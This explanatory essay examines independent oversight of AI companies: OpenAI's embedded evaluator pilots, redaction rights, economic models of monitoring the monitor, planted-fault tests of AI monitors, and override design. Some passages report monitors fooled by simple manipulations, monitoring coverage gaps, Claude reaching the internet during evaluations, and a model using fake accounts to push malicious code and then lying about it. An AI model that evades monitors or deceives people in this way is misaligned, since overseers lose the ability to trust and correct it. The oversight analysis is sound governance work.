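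The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will see the models' unedited reasoning and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

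Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason for leniency, but others remain. The two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 and have yet to agree the details. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has something to lose from an unwelcome report, as the Gujarat auditors did. OpenAI could let the pilot end and make no further offer, without having to dismiss Transluce.

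None of this amounts to the access Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-level". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to its employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

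OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks both sides have a point. He thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work but still hasn't kept Altman's promise.

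### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly, Boise State Public Radio reports.

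OpenAI presents its agreements as a first step and denies that it is offering little. That responds to Korbak's criticism of the programme, but neither this response nor the order of events shows why he and his colleagues lost their jobs. OpenAI may have punished them for objecting inside the company, or it may have dismissed them for an unrelated reason, after which they felt free to speak. Without evidence about how the company made the decision, the dismissals don't prove retaliation.

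Whatever the reason, the case shows that evaluators get much of their information from employees whom OpenAI can dismiss, and an evaluator's contract can't change that. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors approached by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule may prevent leaks of trade secrets, but it also means that someone worried about the company's conduct can't discuss it with the assessors in confidence, at least not through this channel.

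### Reading a report that the company can edit

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it another way. But it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research calls these its "meta-transparency" rights.

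These terms improve on those of an earlier review. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

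Suppose that 20 of every 100 assessments find something serious, and that the company always gets the finding removed on grounds of confidentiality. If the evaluator can't mention the redactions, all 100 reports look reassuring, and readers can't tell which 20 conceal a serious problem. Now suppose the evaluator can warn readers when redactions have affected its conclusions, and that legitimate redactions do so in 8 of the 80 harmless cases. Then 28 reports carry a warning, and 20 of those, or about 71%, conceal a serious problem, while none of the 72 reports without a warning do.

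Under a blanket rule, Transluce can't publish results about any internal-only model, whatever it finds. OpenAI can't use this rule selectively to hide bad news, but readers can't infer anything about the results from their being withheld. Many evaluators worry most about these models because they may be more capable than anything on sale and may already be in use inside the company. The foundation's committee will see the results, and outsiders will have to rely on it to act on them.

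### Voluntary accords and legal duties

OpenAI links its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of several AI companies signed in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it agreed there to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary, so public opinion would be the only check on a company that chose a friendly assessor or stopped using an assessor.

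A law can require audits, and SB 315 in Illinois includes such a duty for AI developers. But Gujarat's factories also had to submit audits, and for years they submitted false reports from auditors they had chosen themselves. The most important details of any such law are who selects the auditor, who sets the fee and who checks the work.

### Sawaf's case against self-governance

Some critics think no improvement to these terms will be enough. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that governance by the party being governed is a contradiction. In his view, a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing at all, and a driver who issues their own licence has no licence. He concludes that AI companies do not govern themselves in any real sense, because they write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

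He makes the same criticism of outside regulators. They can act on AI systems only through what companies report and allow, so the arrangement fails when a company stops cooperating. His example is the March 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, which none of them did.

The argument is hard to fault as a point about what "governance" means, but a company's own safety team can prevent accidents even though its work may not count as governance. Sawaf accepts that internal work measurably reduces the more contained harms, such as offensive output or bad advice to a vulnerable user. His main claim is that this work becomes less reliable as the stakes rise.

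He tests that claim by arranging threats along a spectrum, from harm to one user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take serious actions nobody has approved. For him, a framework passes only if it is adequate at every point on the spectrum at once. He argues that current frameworks all fail because each depends on the developer's cooperation.

A pass-or-fail test can give a bad arrangement and a much better one the same result. Suppose the expected harm each year, on some common scale, is 10 from the contained threats, 20 from misuse and 70 from unauthorised action. A company's internal safeguards prevent 90% of the first, half of the second and none of the third, so they prevent 19 in total. Embedded evaluators then help prevent 40% of the third, which raises the total to 47. If "adequate" means preventing at least 80% at every point, both arrangements fail, though the second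 prevents about two and a half times as much harm. A government that relied on the test would have no reason to prefer the second arrangement.

The test may also be too strict for the institutions Sawaf uses as models. He cites financial audits, drug approval and bank supervision as fields where an outside body can see inside the organisations it governs. But companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, and drug makers run most of the trials on which regulators base their decisions. Both systems have failed at times, but they are probably much better than no oversight.

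The argument for a strict standard is better where a single failure would be irreversible, since success against small harms can't make up for it. But such a standard could still grade arrangements by their weakest point, as Ghanem and Al-Bander do with audits, instead of passing or failing them. Sawaf's central observation still holds under this kind of grading. The interference model also predicts that a party will be least cooperative when an honest report would harm it most. For any arrangement, the useful question is how much protection would remain if the company stopped helping.

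Sawaf proposes an outside layer that evaluates what an AI system does while it runs, and whose decisions are open to inspection. He believes this would offer both access and independence. But the layer would have to be connected to the developer's systems, so it would need either the developer's voluntary cooperation, which Sawaf distrusts, or a law requiring the connection.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

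*Who Can Say No?* defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who are accountable if they don't. In AI, different parties hold the power to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and nothing connects them. Evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything, so the paper proposes a supervisor with the authority to do so.

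The paper presents this as a later step. The first is for each company to publish who can stop a training run or a release, which it can do without waiting for its rivals. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop them, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent. The paper also says that a meaningful answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. If nobody has yet used or tested the stop, the answer can admit that instead.

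OpenAI's published agreements would do poorly by this standard. Transluce's terms, for example, include dates and a route for complaints but no power to halt anything. The assessments can still be useful, because a public warning can lead a customer, a board or a government to act. The Gujarat auditors had no power to close factories either, but they reported to a regulator that had some.

A company that speaks freely to an evaluator who can only give advice may also become more guarded once that person can stop work and delay a product worth billions. A supervisor who stops work too often will face pressure to leave, and never stopping anything may be a sign that the company has captured the supervisor. So the supervisor needs the protections that INTOSAI recommends at least as much as an evaluator does, and probably more.

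### Access and independence

Companies argue that oversight works best with their cooperation because they know their systems best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Apollo Research, an evaluator, agrees that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but adds that an evaluator who works with several developers can build expertise that none of them has.

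A developer fears that an evaluator will carry its secrets to a rival, and the evaluator needs to keep its test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluations have to protect both the secrets and the questions. This is harder when the evaluator works on the company's premises and uses its devices. The evaluator can then see more than an outsider, but the company may also be able to see what the evaluator is looking for.

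Evaluators therefore tend to give up some independence in exchange for access. They accept an approved list of interviewees or a right of redaction because they would otherwise be refused access. An overseer with a legal right to enter doesn't have to make these concessions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses nuclear power stations in the United States, places resident inspectors at each operating plant. The inspectors work there full time, but the agency hires, pays and promotes them. Federal rules require the plant to provide them with office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The plant's owner pays fees that help fund the agency, but it can't withhold them if it dislikes an inspector.

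Inspectors who spend years at the same plant may also come to see its problems as its managers do, or hesitate to make trouble for people they eat lunch with. The agency therefore limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn how the plant works.

The hypothetical figures below show the trade-off. As the inspector gains experience, they notice more problems but become less willing to report them. The share of problems that reach the agency is the share the inspector notices multiplied by the share of those they report.

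| Year at the plant | Problems noticed | Share of those reported | Problems reaching the agency | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 95% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 68% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 70% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 85% | 55% | 47% | 56% |

In this example, the agency should move its inspectors after four years. If it moved them every year, they would be completely candid but would miss most of the problems. Having two inspectors who arrive at different times can reduce the number of problems missed, because one of them always knows the plant.

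OpenAI's pilots last six weeks, which is too little time for an evaluator to grow fond of the company and may also be too little to understand it. According to Mother Jones, the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident had spent six days on site in total before they published their findings. The permanent evaluators that Amodei has promised would have time to learn, but they would need to be rotated. Rotation requires enough qualified people to take turns and an employer other than the AI company to decide when they move.

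Stationing inspectors at a plant and rotating them does not protect their findings from their own superiors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant and already suspected that reactors of this type might have cracks, but it had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The agency's inspector general later found that it had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner expense.

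## Who checks the monitor, and what independence costs

The inspector general who criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over Davis-Besse was monitoring a monitor. Someone has to check the inspector general too, and that person could also be lazy, mistaken or corrupt. Independence makes this problem worse, because a monitor that the overseen party can't control may be one that nobody can control. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss or contradict is safe from pressure, but could also neglect the work without consequence.

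### Guards in a ladder and guards in a circle

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) describes the infinite regress this question suggests. If every guard needs another guard and the supply of guards is limited, enforcement looks impossible.

Hurwicz thinks this is too pessimistic, because the ladder of guards can end with anyone who has their own reason to do the job properly. Some people's ethics rule out corruption, and he calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power to discourage it in others. Voters can also be the top guards, since they suffer from bad enforcement and can remove the officials responsible. Sometimes no guard is needed, as when spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit.

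Self-interest can be enough to motivate people to check a monitor. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests, and the case advanced their careers.

The guards can also be arranged in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says that this works if being watched makes the guards truthful. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle seems open to collusion, because each guard has indirect control over its own monitor. If guard 1 ignores guard 3's laziness, guard 3 can ignore guard 2's, and guard 2 can ignore guard 1's thefts, so all three gain at the owner's expense.

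In practice, people usually stop after one or two levels of checking. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed an internal stress-testing team and METR the passages it had redacted, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Nobody seems to have appointed anyone to check those two reviewers.

It can be reasonable to stop after a few levels of checking because each level usually has less left to fix. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a monitor has stopped doing its job, and that this failure would cost £1 million. Each further level of checking costs £50,000 and finds 90% of the failures left by the level below. The first extra level saves an expected £90,000 and the second only £9,000, so the owner should buy just one. But this assumes that the levels fail independently. If the same person can dismiss the checkers at every level, the extra levels may achieve nothing.

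### The price of silence

A monitor can take a bribe to keep quiet about what it finds. In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies a hierarchy with a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it and an agent who does the work. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces.

If the engineer and the party whose work the engineer checks can't make secret payments to each other, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. If secret payments are possible, the two do better by agreeing on a flattering report and sharing the gain. The owner then gets nothing from hiring the engineer if there is no other evidence of quality.

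The 1986 article's remedy is to make honesty pay at least as well as silence:

reward for reporting ≥ the most the overseen party could offer for silence

Suppose a bad report would cost a worker £10,000. If the engineer's reward for filing it is £4,000, any bribe between £4,000 and £10,000 leaves both better off. A reward of £10,000 rules out any such bribe. If bribery is risky or awkward, so that each pound the worker spends is worth only 60p to the engineer, a reward of £6,000 is enough.

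Few evaluators of AI companies could receive such a reward. A finding that delays a major product might cost the company £100 million, and nobody will pay an evaluator that much for reporting it. It is more practical to limit what the company can offer, for example by barring evaluators from taking a job there afterwards. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than cash. He also points out that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which is another reason to rotate inspectors.

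The overseen party could also pay the monitor not to look in the first place, a possibility that *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to Tirole's model.

Threatening a monitor can cost an agent less than bribing one. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an agent who can retaliate against a monitor. If the principal investigates only after a report, the agent can infer from an investigation that the monitor has reported. A principal can make this harder to infer by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes waiting after receiving one.

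Rewards for reporting can also encourage a monitor to invent findings. Tirole's 1986 model avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. Strulovici instead considers a chain in which each monitor can make a false accusation and the next monitor investigates it.

In a simplified version, the first monitor receives £1,000 for an accusation, and an investigation exposes a false one 80% of the time. The fine for a false accusation must be at least £1,250, or the monitor would gain by accusing people without checking. By Tirole's condition, the second monitor needs a reward of at least £1,250 for exposing the lie, or the first could bribe it to stay silent. The larger reward also gives the second monitor more reason to lie, so the next fine and reward must be larger again. If the reward grows by 25% at each step, the eleventh monitor needs about £9,300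 and the thirty-first about £808,000.

No real budget can support an endless chain of this kind. Strulovici proves that if rewards are capped, no monitor in the chain will investigate honestly. A monitor has no reason to investigate honestly if its successor won't, and the same then applies to the monitor before it.

The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, that any two neighbours in the chain can make a secret deal, and that investigations sometimes fail. Strulovici takes the result as evidence that institutions need some people who behave ethically, like Hurwicz's intervenors. The result is also a good reason to make secret deals difficult.

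### Planted faults

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) shows how one monitor can be enough if the principal sometimes knows the right answer in advance. The 2010 working paper gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking.

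Ann solves this by taking money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the till to know which answer will get him paid.

The payments must be large enough to make counting worth Bob's effort. Suppose Bob values that effort at £1, and Ann takes money on 5% of nights, with the till matching on all others. If she paid the same amount for every correct answer, Bob could always report a match and be right 95% of the time. Counting would raise his chance of being paid by only five percentage points, so Ann would have to offer more than £20 per correct answer to make it worthwhile.

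Rahman instead has Ann pay more for the rarer answer, about £1.05 when Bob correctly reports a match and £20 when he correctly reports a mismatch. Guessing either answer earns Bob £1 a night on average. Counting earns him £2 but takes £1 worth of effort, so he is just willing to count, and slightly larger payments would make him prefer it. His average wage is about £2, compared with more than £20 under the equal payments.

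The same method works for a worker and a supervisor. The principal sometimes secretly tells the worker to shirk, and pays the supervisor for correctly reporting whether the worker did the job.

Planted faults also expose a bad monitor over time. If 5% of shifts contain a planted fault, a monitor that never looks will miss them all, and its chance of going unnoticed for 20 shifts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The figures in the table hold if the principal decides at random, for each shift, whether to plant a fault.

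| Monitor | No missed fault after 20 shifts | After 60 shifts | After 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Looks on half of shifts and finds every fault | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| Always looks but misses 10% of faults | 90% | 74% | 61% |

A single miss does not prove that a monitor is lazy, since even the diligent one in the last row has about a 10% chance of missing a planted fault within 20 shifts. The share of planted faults a monitor misses over a longer period is better evidence.

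Rahman lists many uses of this idea. American airport-security managers project images of bombs onto X-ray screens, police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards. Employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who pay people for small online tasks, mix in images whose quality they already know.

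These tests disrupt work, since the worker does nothing useful on a shift spent shirking. Rahman notes, however, that a harmless signal, such as socks of a different colour, would work as well if the monitor has to report it. Rarer tests disrupt less work but require larger payments. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, she would have to pay Bob £100 for catching it.

The scheme also fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction. Strulovici adds that the principal and the worker might collude. Whoever plants the faults must therefore want to know the truth, which is doubtful if the monitor is supposed to oversee the principal.

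### How AI companies test their own monitors

The synthetic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI use to test their monitors are planted faults of this kind. According to GovAI, only these two companies have published anything about monitors that review agents' work afterwards, and their results don't include how well the human reviewers perform.

The AI monitor and the human reviewer can fail for different reasons. The monitor has no wage to protect and doesn't get bored, so planted faults mainly measure how well it works. Human reviewers may stop paying attention after weeks of harmless transcripts. If each of the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic review in a week had a 5% chance of being a planted attack, a team that approved everything unread would have only about an 8% chance of getting through the week without being caught.

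Where the fault enters the system also matters, because a synthetic transcript fed directly to a monitor can't reveal that real transcripts never reach it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, in a pilot assessment, found that Anthropic's monitoring missed all internal traffic outside Claude Code and all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. A harmless planted action by a real agent in a randomly chosen part of the company might have exposed either gap.

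METR also found that simple manipulations reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when the monitors were warned about them. Tests with planted attacks measure resistance to such manipulations only if the tester includes them in the attacks. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's published tests, the company designs the attacks, plants them and grades the results. An outsider could plant the attacks instead without learning much about how the monitor works, but the company would have to give that person access.

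### The monitor's own mistakes

An independent monitor is one more component that can break, and it will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,009 alarms, of which only one in 112 is real. Reviewers may reasonably come to expect false alarms and then miss the nine real ones.

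Monitoring can also delay work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in 2026 the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. It had to modify the design so that training would not give the model a reason to evade the monitoring. Even after that, some environments stayed paused until people could review them or a better classifier was ready.

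Most of these drawbacks come from monitoring in general. A monitor controlled by the overseen party also raises false alarms, and that party may be tempted to reduce them by making the monitor less sensitive. Independence adds the cost of separate equipment and staff, and perhaps some errors because the monitor has less context.

Planted faults can reduce the damage from false alarms. If 50 planted attacks reach reviewers each day alongside the 1,009 ordinary alarms, about one alarm in 18 contains something to find. Reviewers then have more reason to read each alarm carefully, though they also have 50 more to review each day.

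### What outsiders can add

Outsiders' distance from the people they oversee protects them from pressure, but it usually also means they know less than those people do. An evaluator who misunderstands a system may ask for the wrong records or mistake a normal event for a dangerous one. Closer access can teach evaluators more, but it can also make them less independent.

Outsiders can be useful without knowing more than insiders. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and disclosed three incidents. The search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

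Anthropic's own employees found the missing transcripts because they had to prepare a complete set for someone outside the company. METR did not find them, so this doesn't prove that outsiders search better. The employees might have found them eventually, but the outside request gave them a reason to look again.

### Who holds the override

Even an independent monitor needs an override, because operators sometimes need to switch off a monitor that has gone wrong. If a monitor wrongly blocks a hospital's agent from ordering medicine, it could do more harm than the agent would, and operators couldn't reasonably wait for a committee.

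The danger of an override depends on who holds it. In the interference model, a violation gains the overseen party 5 and getting caught loses it 10. If that party can use the override freely and secretly, the violation is worth the full 5. If using the override sends a record to an outsider who has a 60% chance of recognising the abuse, the expected value falls to 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1. The override still works in an emergency, but the overseen party can expect to lose by abusing it.

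Anthropic had an override without such a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use also applied to contractors' conversations. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging, so no reviewer received the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later had Claude Sonnet 5 check them. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

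That setting should have turned off only the blocking. Someone else should have controlled the logging, since a false alarm can justify letting an action through but rarely justifies leaving it unrecorded. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A safer override might work as follows:

1. The operator states a reason and asks to suspend one particular check.
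2. A third party outside the operator's chain of command approves the request. In an emergency, the operator can go ahead at once, but the third party receives an immediate alert.
3. The suspension ends automatically after, say, an hour.
4. Recording continues throughout, in a log that neither the operator nor the agent can change.
5. The third party reviews every use afterwards.

The emergency route is harder to defend for irreversible actions because the alert may arrive too late. The third party could also become careless, so the principal could test it with planted requests it should refuse.

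Who counts as a third party depends on whom the monitor oversees. If it oversees an AI agent, the company's engineers can hold the override as long as the agent can't use it or impersonate them. If it oversees the company, those engineers work for the party being overseen, so someone outside the company has to hold the override.

### Rules that the agent carries

Some people think outside supervision is the wrong approach. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, argues that central platforms can't keep up with thousands of agents that make decisions in seconds and start other agents. Mavračić, who founded a company in the field, proposes giving each agent executable rules that travel with it. An insulin pump, for example, would check its sensors and limits before each dose, and would withhold any risky dose and alert a doctor.

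The point about speed is a good one, because a pump can't wait for a decision from an office in another city, particularly if its connection fails. But a check can be close to an agent without being under its control. A separate chip in the pump, with its own sensor and a fixed maximum dose, would decide just as quickly, and the agent could not change the decision. Mavračić's proposal leaves unclear whether the rules would be separate in this way or part of the agent's own reasoning.

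A written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, even if the agent understands it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, includes the rule to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". According to Semafor, the company's Claude Mythos model nevertheless deceived people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It used fake accounts to press a developer to accept malicious code, then claimed that the code was an innocent mistake. The test involved a request for offensive hacking, so the model may have put the task ahead of the rule. This single case doesn't show how often the rule fails.

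There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. In *Epi-Logic*, a conceptual paper on agents that keep working from outdated assumptions, Wetzk (2026) proposes that an outside monitor with different signals will notice the problem more reliably than the agent itself, but presents this as an assumption that still needs testing. The design requires at least one source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on.

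Outside monitoring and rules that the agent has learned to accept also work well together. Suppose an agent without good rules misbehaves in 1% of tasks and an outside monitor catches 80% of those violations. Out of 100,000 tasks, 200 violations go undetected. If rules that the agent has learned to accept reduce its misbehaviour to 0.1%, only 20 go undetected, provided that the remaining violations are no harder to catch. With the rules but no monitor, all 100 would go undetected, and nobody would have a reliable way to find out whether the rules had stopped working.
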